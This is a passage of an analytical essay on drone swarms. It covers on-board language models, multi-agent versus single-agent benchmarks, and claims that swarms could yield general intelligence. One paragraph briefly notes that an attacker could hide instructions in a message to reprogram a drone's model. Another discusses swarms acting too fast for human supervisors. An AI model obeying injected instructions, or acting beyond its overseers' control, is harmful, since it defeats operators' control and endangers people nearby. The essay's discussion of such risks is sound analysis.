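During the mission, the swarm gained an ability that its original program lacked. No flock or racing drone in the earlier experiments did this. But the engineers had foreseen the problem, and their standard message to the model already gave the size of possible obstacles and the distance to keep from them. The solution also came from one outside model, and the robots' interaction only supplied the data and distributed the answer.

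The robots also formed a temporary hierarchy with a replaceable leader, so they were not a fully decentralised swarm. The hierarchy let the model write code for the whole group. Zhu and colleagues chose it partly to avoid working out which individual rules would produce the right group behaviour.

### What a model costs a small aircraft

None of the robots in these experiments carried the model it used. Strobel and colleagues argue that a truly autonomous swarm needs models on board, because a drone underground or in a disaster area may have no connection to a server.

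Memory is one obstacle. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that steer drones from camera images. One of the smallest, Cosmos3-Edge-2B, needs 10.5 gigabytes, more than 50,000 times the memory of the Crazyflie's main processor. A computer made for larger robots could hold the model, but it would be far too heavy and use far too much power for a Crazyflie.

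Delay is another problem. The 2024 team ran a very small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, and it produced 10 to 12 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A short flight command is about 30 tokens long, so it would take roughly three seconds to generate. A drone moving at 8 metres per second, like the faster Budapest flocks, would cover more than 20 metres in that time. A conventional controller would therefore still have to keep the drone balanced and avoid collisions.

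Larger models on servers also took seconds to respond. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most successful model in the simulated single-drone tests, completed 64% of them but took 3.5 seconds per step. On a real drone, it failed all ten attempts to follow a target moving at only 0.15 metres per second. Park and colleagues then trained Cosmos3-Edge-2B on examples of drone actions. It responded in 0.6 seconds and passed five of the same ten tests. That time was measured on a powerful server processor, so it does not show how fast the model would run on a drone.

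Faster models are usually less capable. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026), which used one language-model agent to manage a whole drone swarm, found that models built for quick responses typically performed worse than larger ones.

Language models also fail in ways that simple controllers don't. A model may call a function that the robot does not have, though this usually causes an error that software can detect. An attacker could hide instructions in a message and reprogram the drone that reads it. Messages accumulate as the swarm grows, which lengthens each model's input and slows its answers. Strobel and colleagues suggest limiting how far messages travel and which commands a model may issue. These limits make the swarm safer but restrict how it can respond to unforeseen events.

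### One pilot or a commander with four pilots

Park and colleagues also compared two ways of flying four simulated drones. In one, a single model received all four camera images and steered every drone. In the other, a commander model sent written orders to four pilot models, each steering one drone. The hardest mission was to find three signs, add up the numbers on them, and fly to the end of the corridor marked with the total.

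All nine models without special drone training did better as commanders than as the only pilot. As the only pilot, a model had to produce four actions at once, which was slow, and the smaller models often gave every drone the same action. Qwen3.5-27B did this in 75% of its movement commands.

This is weaker evidence for teamwork than it looks, because the four pilots were always copies of Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a capable Google model for robots. A weak model that became the commander therefore also gained four pilots better than itself. Qwen3.5-2B succeeded in 3% of missions as the lone pilot and 50% as commander, but much of that improvement may be due to the pilots.

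The fairest comparison uses Gemini Robotics-ER 2 in every role. It completed 16 of 30 missions alone and 23 of 30 when commanding four copies of itself. The command structure seems to help, but it also used five models instead of one and gave the commander a map of the area. With only 30 missions, luck could also explain part of the difference.

The commander's ability mattered most on the hardest mission. With the same four pilots, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each succeeded 80% of the time, while no other commander exceeded 40%. In flights with two real drones, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five of six missions, Claude Opus 5 in three and a smaller model in one. These groups solved a problem that required reasoning, but one central model did the calculations and gave the orders.

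### Ten agents and a hidden number

A group without a commander has to coordinate through its members' own choices. Riedl studied this in October 2025 with a guessing game for language-model agents, without using robots.

In the main experiment, each group had ten agents running on GPT-4.1. In every round, each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, see each other's guesses or find out how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

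The game is hard because a sensible strategy for one agent fails when all ten use it. Suppose the target is 87 and every agent repeatedly guesses the middle of the remaining range. They soon all guess 9, for a total of 90, and then all guess 8, for a total of 80. Ten agents making the same guess can only reach multiples of ten. To win, they have to make different guesses, for example seven guessing 9 and three guessing 8.

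Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions:

- **Plain:** the agents received the rules and advice to guess the midpoint.
- **Persona:** each agent also received a character, with a name, a job and a personality.
- **Persona and others:** the agents also had to think about what the others might guess, and adapt their own guess to complement the group.

Riedl measured synergy partly with Ψ, which tests whether a feature of the group predicts its own future better than the members do separately. The feature was the gap between the group's total and the target. After correction for chance, the typical score was above zero under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5% of the groups passed the test individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the evidence depends on pooling the groups.

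A second measure tested for synergy in pairs of agents, and 32% of groups passed. The share was lowest, at 18%, when the agents were instructed to think about each other. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only under this instruction, but the best pair within each three predicted it about as well. The instruction therefore seems to have made the agents more aligned, but it is less clear that it made them more synergistic. When Riedl divided the data more finely, the result for synergy depended on which baseline he used.

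### When the groups did better

The three sets of instructions did not produce significantly different success rates with GPT-4.1. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents share) predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both. This makes sense because agents in the game have to respond to the same target but must not all respond in the same way. There was only marginal evidence that the instruction to think about others improved performance by increasing synergy.

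Riedl also repeated the game with four other models, and the choice of model often made a larger difference than the instructions. The percentages are the shares of groups that found the target:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

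With the plain instructions and the same rules of interaction, replacing the small Llama model with the large one raised success by 42 percentage points. Giving the agents personas added up to 20 points, so differences between the agents also mattered. The two effects are hard to separate, because a more capable agent may also be better at coordinating.

More reasoning did not always help. Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the others were doing, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. A drone that relied on a model stuck in such a loop would not receive its next command.

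Larger groups also did worse in preliminary tests with 3 to 15 agents, where each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. A single agent guessing numbers from 0 to 500 could find any target in at most nine guesses by halving the range, so the difficulty came from dividing the task among ten agents. Riedl did not test a lone agent and says the experiment was not meant to show that groups outperform individuals.

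### Better members or better interaction?

A group of language models may beat a single model simply because it gets more attempts. Researchers can check this by having the same number of models answer independently and then taking a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates the two effects:

group − single = (vote − single) + (group − vote)

Each term stands for a success rate. The first bracket is the gain from extra attempts, and the second is what communication adds.

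In Choi and colleagues' 2025 results, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses, a single model answered 67.0% of questions correctly on average, and five models that debated answered 71.5%. A simple vote on the five models' first answers, before any debate, scored 74.7%, so the debate lowered the group's score by about 3 points. Across nine studies, 53 of 123 cases in which a group had beaten a single attempt showed no advantage over repeated sampling.

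Even the vote may be too weak an opponent, because models that debate also have to read each other's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent attempts would use as much text as one debate:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *K* is the number of models, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the share of each attempt's text that is the answer rather than the question. For five models, two rounds and *r* = 1/2, *k* is 10 + 10 = 20, so the fair comparison for this debate is a vote among 20 attempts.

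Other controlled comparisons found similar results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), a single model matched or beat groups of models on multi-step questions when both could do the same amount of reasoning. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no significant difference between a team and a single agent that made the same number of model calls.

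Other evidence favours groups. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by splitting it into single steps. No lone agent comes close to this. Groups should also become competitive when one model cannot make good use of everything in its input. The lone pilots that sent all four drones the same way probably had this problem.

### The comparison a drone swarm needs

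For drones, the test needs four groups of equal size. Two would have simple controllers and two would have language models, and in each pair only one group could communicate. Suppose they search for 20 survivors, with these invented results:

| | No communication | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Simple controllers | 4 found | 8 found |
| Language models | 12 found | 14 found |

Language models raised the total in the communicating groups from 8 survivors to 14. Most of that improvement would come from better individual drones, because communication added only 2 survivors among the drones with language models, compared with 4 among the simple ones. Comparing only the two communicating groups could therefore wrongly suggest that the models had made the swarm's interaction more intelligent.

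The silent drones should also get as much computing as the communicating ones. Another control would replace real messages with messages from a different flight, to test whether the content of the messages matters or only the extra processing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used a similar control in a text task where each model held different evidence. The models that exchanged real messages did worse than those that received mismatched ones, and worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

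Drones in different places have different information, so one can tell another something it could not have worked out itself. Models debating a shared question lack this advantage if they all have the same input. Their messages cannot then add information about the answer, though they may prompt further useful thinking. The text task shows that having different information is not enough by itself, because the models also have to pass on the relevant facts and use them correctly.

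Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, as the drones in the Swarm Forge trial seem to have done. Riedl and Rosas argue that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can provide only redundant information. Giving the drones different models might help, but communication can remove the benefit. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) found that models which read each other's complete solutions became alike within one round, mainly because they stayed close to the first solution they received. A drone might therefore help its neighbours more by reporting a blocked corridor than by sending them its whole plan.

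## How strong is the argument that swarms could lead to autonomous intelligence?

People who expect a breakthrough from swarms make claims that vary widely in strength. The most modest is that groups of drones will gain useful abilities that no single member has. A stronger claim is that swarms will bring surprising advances in autonomy. The strongest is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any task a person can, could arise from many limited units. Even good evidence for the most modest claim may not support the strongest.

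### Who makes which claim

In *UAV Swarming?*, written for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Clough (2002) made the modest claim that swarms would be useful, but only in niches. He informally defined swarming as getting "a bunch of small cheap dumb things" to do the job of an expensive smart one. Suitable tasks included searching an area without a map, distracting an enemy and confusing anti-aircraft guns. Swarms appealed partly because they might reduce software costs. Clough expected an autonomous aircraft to need up to 4.5 million lines of code at about $600 a line, or $2.7 billion, and hoped that simple interacting rules could replace some of that code.

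According to Crogan's *Visions of Swarming Robots*, the military analyst Paul Scharre predicted "true swarming", in which cooperation among machines produces "a coherent, intelligent whole". Scharre made the prediction in *The Coming Swarm*, a 2014 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He also expected AI to fall short of human intelligence in many respects, and wanted people to supervise the swarm. Theraulaz and Hattenberger express a similar but more cautious hope for collective intelligence.

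The boldest claim comes from people who write about software. *The gathering swarm*, Gharbawi's 2025 essay on the Bank of England's staff blog, argues that AGI is more likely to come from many interacting specialist systems than from one powerful system, and that nobody would need to design the whole. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar idea "patchwork AGI". In its example, four agents produce a financial report that none could produce alone: one plans it, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. A large enough network of this kind might cover most of what people can do.

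Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind present this as a possibility that safety researchers should prepare for, which is easier to defend than a prediction. Their agents are far more capable than a drone that follows three flocking rules, so anyone who applies the idea to drone swarms needs further reasons to think it holds for drones.

### What ant colonies can support

Gharbawi first argues from nature. Ant colonies build nests although no ant plans the work, and brains reason although no neuron thinks. These examples prove that limited units can form a capable whole if they interact in the right way, but they don't show that the right way is easy to find.

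Ants' rules evolved over millions of years, as colonies whose rules worked badly died out. Drones have no such history, but Clough replied that engineers could run evolution on a computer, and the Budapest group later did so to tune its flock. However, a computer search tests a swarm only on what people put into the simulator and the score, whereas an ant colony has to survive everything it meets, from floods to rival colonies. The Budapest search could improve the flock's spacing and turns, but it couldn't have produced drones that recognise a fallen tree, because the rules couldn't express such a skill and the score didn't reward it.

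An ant colony can also keep spare workers much more easily than a swarm can keep spare quadcopters in the air. Clough cites research suggesting that ants are productive only 40% of the time, and explains that the spare workers help a colony survive losses. A resting ant uses little energy, whereas a quadcopter waiting in the air drains its battery almost as fast as one that is working.

Clough also used nature to set a limit on swarms, with the rule of thumb "Stupid Things Swarm, Smart Things Team". By a team he meant a group whose members have plans, distinct roles and some understanding of each other's roles. He inferred that swarms of simple machines could do about as much as animals do through emergent behaviour. That inference is hasty, because machines can have radios, maps and other equipment that no insect has evolved. Still, ants have lived in colonies for more than 100 million years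 without any colony developing general intelligence, so they are poor evidence for the boldest claim, though good evidence for the modest one.

### Brains, neural networks and societies

The brain is a better example because it does have general intelligence, but it also has far more connections than any swarm. A neuron in the human cortex typically receives thousands of connections, and the whole brain has roughly 100 trillion. If each of 1,000 drones received signals from all the others, the swarm would have 1,000 × 999 one-way links, or just under a million, which is about 100 million times fewer than the brain has. Actual swarms have fewer still. For example, the drones near Bordeaux each responded to two neighbours at a time.

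The brain's connections also change with experience, whereas nearly all the swarms flown so far have kept fixed rules during the flight.

A swarm might need far fewer links than a brain because a drone is much more capable than a neuron. But that difference also makes the brain a much weaker analogy for a swarm. We can learn little about a hundred complicated drones with slow, unreliable radios from what billions of simple, tightly connected neurons can do together.

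Language models are more like the brain than drone swarms are. A language model has fairly general abilities, yet it consists of a huge number of simple calculations, none of which understands a sentence. In this sense, it is a real example of the boldest claim. However, the calculations run on closely connected chips, and one training process adjusts them all towards the same objective. The example therefore supports using many units, but also keeping them close together and training them centrally, which is the opposite of a decentralised swarm.

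Gharbawi's other analogy is human society, which has produced science and technology that no individual could. But the members of a society are generally intelligent before they join, and they can explain their ideas to each other and write them down for later generations. The analogy gives good reason to expect more from groups of capable agents, and perhaps to build more capable drones, but not to expect intelligence from a crowd of simple ones.

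The same difference weakens Gharbawi's answer to a common objection, that the parts of a distributed AGI might develop conflicting goals and lose any shared identity. He replies that societies manage such conflicts through norms and institutions. But people can understand a rule, notice when someone breaks it and argue for a change. A drone that only adjusts its speed to its neighbours can do none of this, so its designers would have to settle the conflicts in advance.

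### Does a larger swarm become a smarter one?

Another reason for optimism is that large systems sometimes change abruptly. A flock goes from disorder to moving together within a narrow critical region, so a swarm might cross a similar threshold and become intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues expect the intelligence of AI groups to grow with the number of agents and the amount of interaction, given enough computing power. They think a patchwork AGI could arrive gradually or suddenly.

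However, a swarm can enter a new phase of motion without gaining a new ability. The particles in Vicsek's model follow the same rule with the same information before and after they align. Once aligned, they can travel together, but they can't solve any problem that they couldn't solve before. Less noise or a stronger response to neighbours can produce this change without adding members to the group.

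Many benefits of size are gradual and easy to predict. Suppose that each drone has a probability *p* of finding a missing person within an hour, and that the drones search independently. The probability that at least one of *N* drones succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 0.1, ten drones succeed 65% of the time, 22 succeed 90%, 44 succeed 99% and 66 succeed 99.9%. Clough recommends this kind of calculation for deciding how many drones to send. Adding drones greatly raises the chance of success, but each extra drone adds less than the one before, and no drone learns to search better.

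Some swarms do gain a new ability once they reach a certain size. The simulated blimps could cross a wall only when three of them stacked up. Clough also expected each group behaviour to have a critical mass below which it breaks down, and noted that some tasks have a maximum group size above which efficiency falls. These examples support the modest claim. But the blimps' threshold depended on the height of the wall, and adding more blimps would not make them better at working out how to solve a different problem, such as opening a door.

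The sudden change that Tomašev and colleagues describe could more plausibly happen if someone introduced a much better orchestrator, a program that divides up the work and gives each part to the most suitable agent. This could quickly make an existing network far more capable. But an orchestrator is a central planner, so the network would improve by giving up the decentralised control that defines a swarm. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for a version without an orchestrator, in which agents find each other and buy or borrow the skills they lack. That would be closer to a swarm, but its members would have to recognise what they can't do and describe what they need.

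### What past surprises predict

Groups of agents have surprised their designers before. One-bit robots produced many unplanned patterns, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to ride on boxes, and racing drones learned to block a rival. The argument is that experts who failed to foresee these behaviours can't rule out a much larger surprise, such as autonomous intelligence.

They can't, but this doesn't show how large the chance is. Researchers are also more likely to publish a surprising result than the many runs in which nothing unexpected happens, which makes surprises seem more common than they are. A surprise can just as easily be a failure. Clough warns that a small change in conditions may make a swarm behave completely differently, and compares this to the difference between bees that gather pollen and bees that attack.

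The surprising behaviours seen so far have been limited to patterns and tactics within tasks that people set up. The hide-and-seek players' tactics helped them little on related tasks. To support the bolder claims, a group would have to make discoveries that it can use on other tasks.

One reply is that the robots were very simple, and that better robots would produce more sophisticated emergent behaviour. This is likely, but a good part of the improvement would then come from the individual robots. In Riedl's guessing game, for instance, a larger language model often made more difference than new instructions on how to think about the group.

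Gharbawi's examples from AI have the same problem. He describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, as several specialised agents that reach expert level by interacting. DeepMind did train a league of agents against each other, but a single network then played each match. As with the racing drones, interaction helped produce a skill that one agent could use alone. Gharbawi concedes that none of his examples has the agency and intention that general intelligence requires, and offers them only as a foundation for imagining a distributed form of it.

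### Would war force the breakthrough?

War tests drones faster and more harshly than any laboratory does. They fly in bad weather and under radio jamming, against opponents who adapt. Because failures get people killed, armies will pay for improvements. Crogan, drawing on the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, describes how forces try out robotic weapons in real operations and developers use the results in the next version.

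But such pressure favours whatever works soonest, which need not be a swarm. Auterion's drones in Ukraine, for example, reportedly act individually. Jamming is a good reason to put more intelligence on board, but it can cut the links between drones as well as the link to the operator, and then the most useful drone is one that can finish the job alone. Decentralised coordination has the clearest advantage when a drone cannot reach its operator but can still communicate with nearby drones.

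Crogan's main subject is how think tanks promote this future. In a study for the RAND Corporation in 2000, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt warned that military swarming could not closely follow swarming in animals. Crogan observes that they gave no reason and went on to compare ants, bees, wolves and mosquitoes with submarine packs, guerrillas and football hooligans. The criticism is fair, because readers who aren't told where a comparison fails can't judge how much it proves, and may be persuaded by it anyway.

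Scharre illustrated the swarm with animated maps on which robot symbols attack enemy symbols. Crogan points out that the maps contain no villages, farmers or buses, and that *The Coming Swarm* has no substantial discussion of how to tell fighters from civilians. The omission is serious because the drones in the Swarm Forge trial went wrong in recognising targets.

Crogan calls the likely result of swarm warfare "emergent stupidity". Soldiers learn judgement partly from experience, and they would get less experience if machines did most of the fighting. Scharre relies on human common sense to restrain a swarm, but also warns of "flash wars" that develop faster than leaders can respond. Crogan asks how supervisors could understand such a crisis in time to stop it.

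None of this shows that swarms will remain incapable. A swarm too fast for its supervisors might be very effective, and Crogan objects to what people would lose by using it. His criticism does weaken the think tanks' predictions as evidence, since he describes them as part of an effort to influence military spending. However confident the predictions are, they would still need to be tested.

### Where autonomy has advanced

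By late 2026, the clearest progress towards autonomous intelligence has come from general models, each trained by one company as a single system. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about its November 2026 model, reports a score of 41.3%. The previous version scored 17.9%, and two other leading models scored about 21%.

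The projects test much of what autonomous intelligence means, because the agent must work out for itself how to reach the client's goal. Progress has also extended beyond office work. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9% between the two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports that the new model designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics.

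A supporter of swarms could object that the comparison is unfair. Companies spend vastly more on general models than anyone spends on swarm research, and no comparable benchmark shows how fast swarms are improving. Freelance projects are also done on a computer, where a model has more time to work than a drone has in flight. These differences make it hard to say how far swarms could get with equal investment, but the advances so far have come from general models.

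The improvement in single agents is a particular problem for the patchwork hypothesis. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that no single agent came close to the full range of human skills, and that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Anthropic now says Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days. As single agents gain the skills they lacked, a group becomes less likely to reach general intelligence before its members do.

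Tomašev and colleagues also argue that businesses will keep using many cheaper specialists because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks. Lower prices weaken this argument but don't remove it, because a specialist may always be slightly cheaper. This is a good reason to expect large networks of agents, and much of the work may take place in them, but it doesn't show that a network will be the first to have general ability.

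### A theorem and a thousand agents

The best evidence for groups comes from mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of agents running an internal Anthropic model, directed by one researcher, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The agents spent 11 days turning a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof into 13 million lines of code.

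The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, and *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that they duplicated work. The agents succeeded after moving to the Prove2Me platform, where a shared graph links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could check the graph to see what to prove next. This resembles the stigmergy of termites, with finished proofs as the traces.

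The researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions, such as to finish a certain theorem soon. The agents also corrected each other. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent dropped its plan after another pointed out a mistake. The agents benefited from these exchanges, which nobody had scripted individually.

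In a second experiment, the group was much larger and no researcher steered it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the first group's output and a proof one-seventh as long. The agents could claim tasks and leave notes in a shared database. But the experimenters also gave them 59 intermediate milestones, 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first group had already proved, and a hierarchy in which one lead had instructions to divide the problem among 999 helpers.

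Clough's distinction between swarms and teams helps to show what kind of group this was:

| | Swarm | Team | The 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way of acting | Reacts | Plans | Planned |
| Members | Nearly identical | Varied, with distinct roles | One model in two roles |
| Messages | Simple, to anyone | Detailed, often to one member | Detailed notes and assignments |
| Loss of a member | Does little harm | Can cripple the group | Probably minor for a helper, worse for the lead |

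Like a swarm, it had many similar members, but it worked like a team. The first group was less hierarchical, since agents could choose tasks from the graph. But they could also see the state of the whole project in the graph, which no member of a decentralised swarm can do.

Each member could also read and write advanced mathematics, so the group didn't have to create that ability. The group certainly added speed. The first proof took about six billion tokens of output and the second about two billion. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 230 days to write the second, even if it never lost track of its work. Cutting this to little more than a day is a great achievement, but a lead agent can do that by dividing the work among many copies, without any emergent intelligence.

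Formal proof is unusually well suited to dividing work among agents. They can prove separate statements, and a program checks every finished piece, so one agent's mistake can't go unnoticed and affect the rest of the proof. No such program checks a drone's report to its neighbours that a corridor is safe.

The Fermat result was also a translation of known mathematics. The mathematician with a grant to do the same work thinks it reveals nothing about mathematics itself, but a lot about what formalisation can now do (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). Google (2026) provides a better example of new results. Its orchestrated agents used the model Gemini 3.7 Flash to solve seven open problems in mathematics and computer science, which supports the idea that a well-organised group can make discoveries. But the same model failed every attempt to follow a slowly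 moving target in the drone tests by Park and colleagues, so success in mathematics does not carry over easily to flight.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one treats another as a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear answer. They struggle when they have to deal with each other as lasting peers with no hierarchy, which is how a decentralised swarm normally works.

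*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents serving several users in four simulated settings, such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped with the budget. The comparison is a little unfair to swarms, because the agents represented users with different wishes, while the drones in a swarm normally share a goal. But together with the Fermat runs, it suggests that strong agents achieve most when they have a leader or a view of the whole project. Directed teams therefore support the idea that groups can do more than individuals, but give little support to the claim that decentralised swarms will become intelligent.

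### A fair test

Tomašev and colleagues propose that patchwork AGI has arrived, as a sign to look for, when a network of agents routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Requiring breadth is sensible because it rules out a group that does only one kind of task well. But outperforming a single member is too easy a test, because the group also has more equipment.

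A fairer comparison would pit the swarm against a system with the same total computing and sensing. Suppose each of 20 drones carries a camera and a computer. In the swarm, each drone makes its own decisions and communicates with its neighbours. In the rival system, one model with as much computing power as all 20 onboard computers combined receives all 20 camera images and steers all 20 aircraft. The two systems then differ only in where the decisions take place. A third arrangement could put all the cameras and computers on one large aircraft, which would show how much of the benefit comes from being in many places.

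The test should use tasks that neither system was built for. Someone outside both teams would choose the tasks after the designs were final, and nobody could then retrain the systems or offer hints. Drones designed to search a forest might have to trace smoke through a warehouse, or find a dry route out of a flooded town and lead people along it. If the true success rates were 50% and 70%, each system would have to attempt about 90 tasks to give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Many of the flight experiments with learning drones had ten attempts or fewer.

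A fair comparison also requires both systems to have the same task, as Anthropic's search for software flaws illustrates. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the experiments, reports that independent agents found 21 flaws with about 6.5 million tokens of output, while a coordinated group of 45 found 266 with about 27 million. The group used roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents 310,000, but about half of the group's discoveries were in code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the code that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so coordination changed what the agents found more than how many tokens they needed per flaw.

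Another of these experiments is closer to the proposed test. When important facts were scattered among several agents, most groups struggled to combine them. The best group reached about 85% accuracy, less than a single agent could achieve with all the facts. The central model in the drone test would also have all the facts for as long as its radio worked.

The test should therefore include flights with poor radio contact. The swarm would probably win these, because a central model that loses its connection can no longer receive the drones' sensor data or control them. That result would matter a great deal to rescuers and would support the modest claim. To support the bolder claims, the swarm would have to win with the radio working, on tasks that require reasoning.

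Engineers could also test the boldest claim, that intelligence comes from interaction among limited units, by dividing the same total computing power among 1, 5, 20 and 100 drones. If the claim is right, performance on unfamiliar tasks should improve as the units become smaller and more numerous, at least up to a point. With present models, the opposite seems more likely. If 20 drones shared the 10.5 gigabytes of memory that one of Park and colleagues' smallest models needs, each would have about half a gigabyte, too little to hold the model. Each drone could run part of the model and pass its results on by radio, but the swarm would then be a single neural network with very slow connections.
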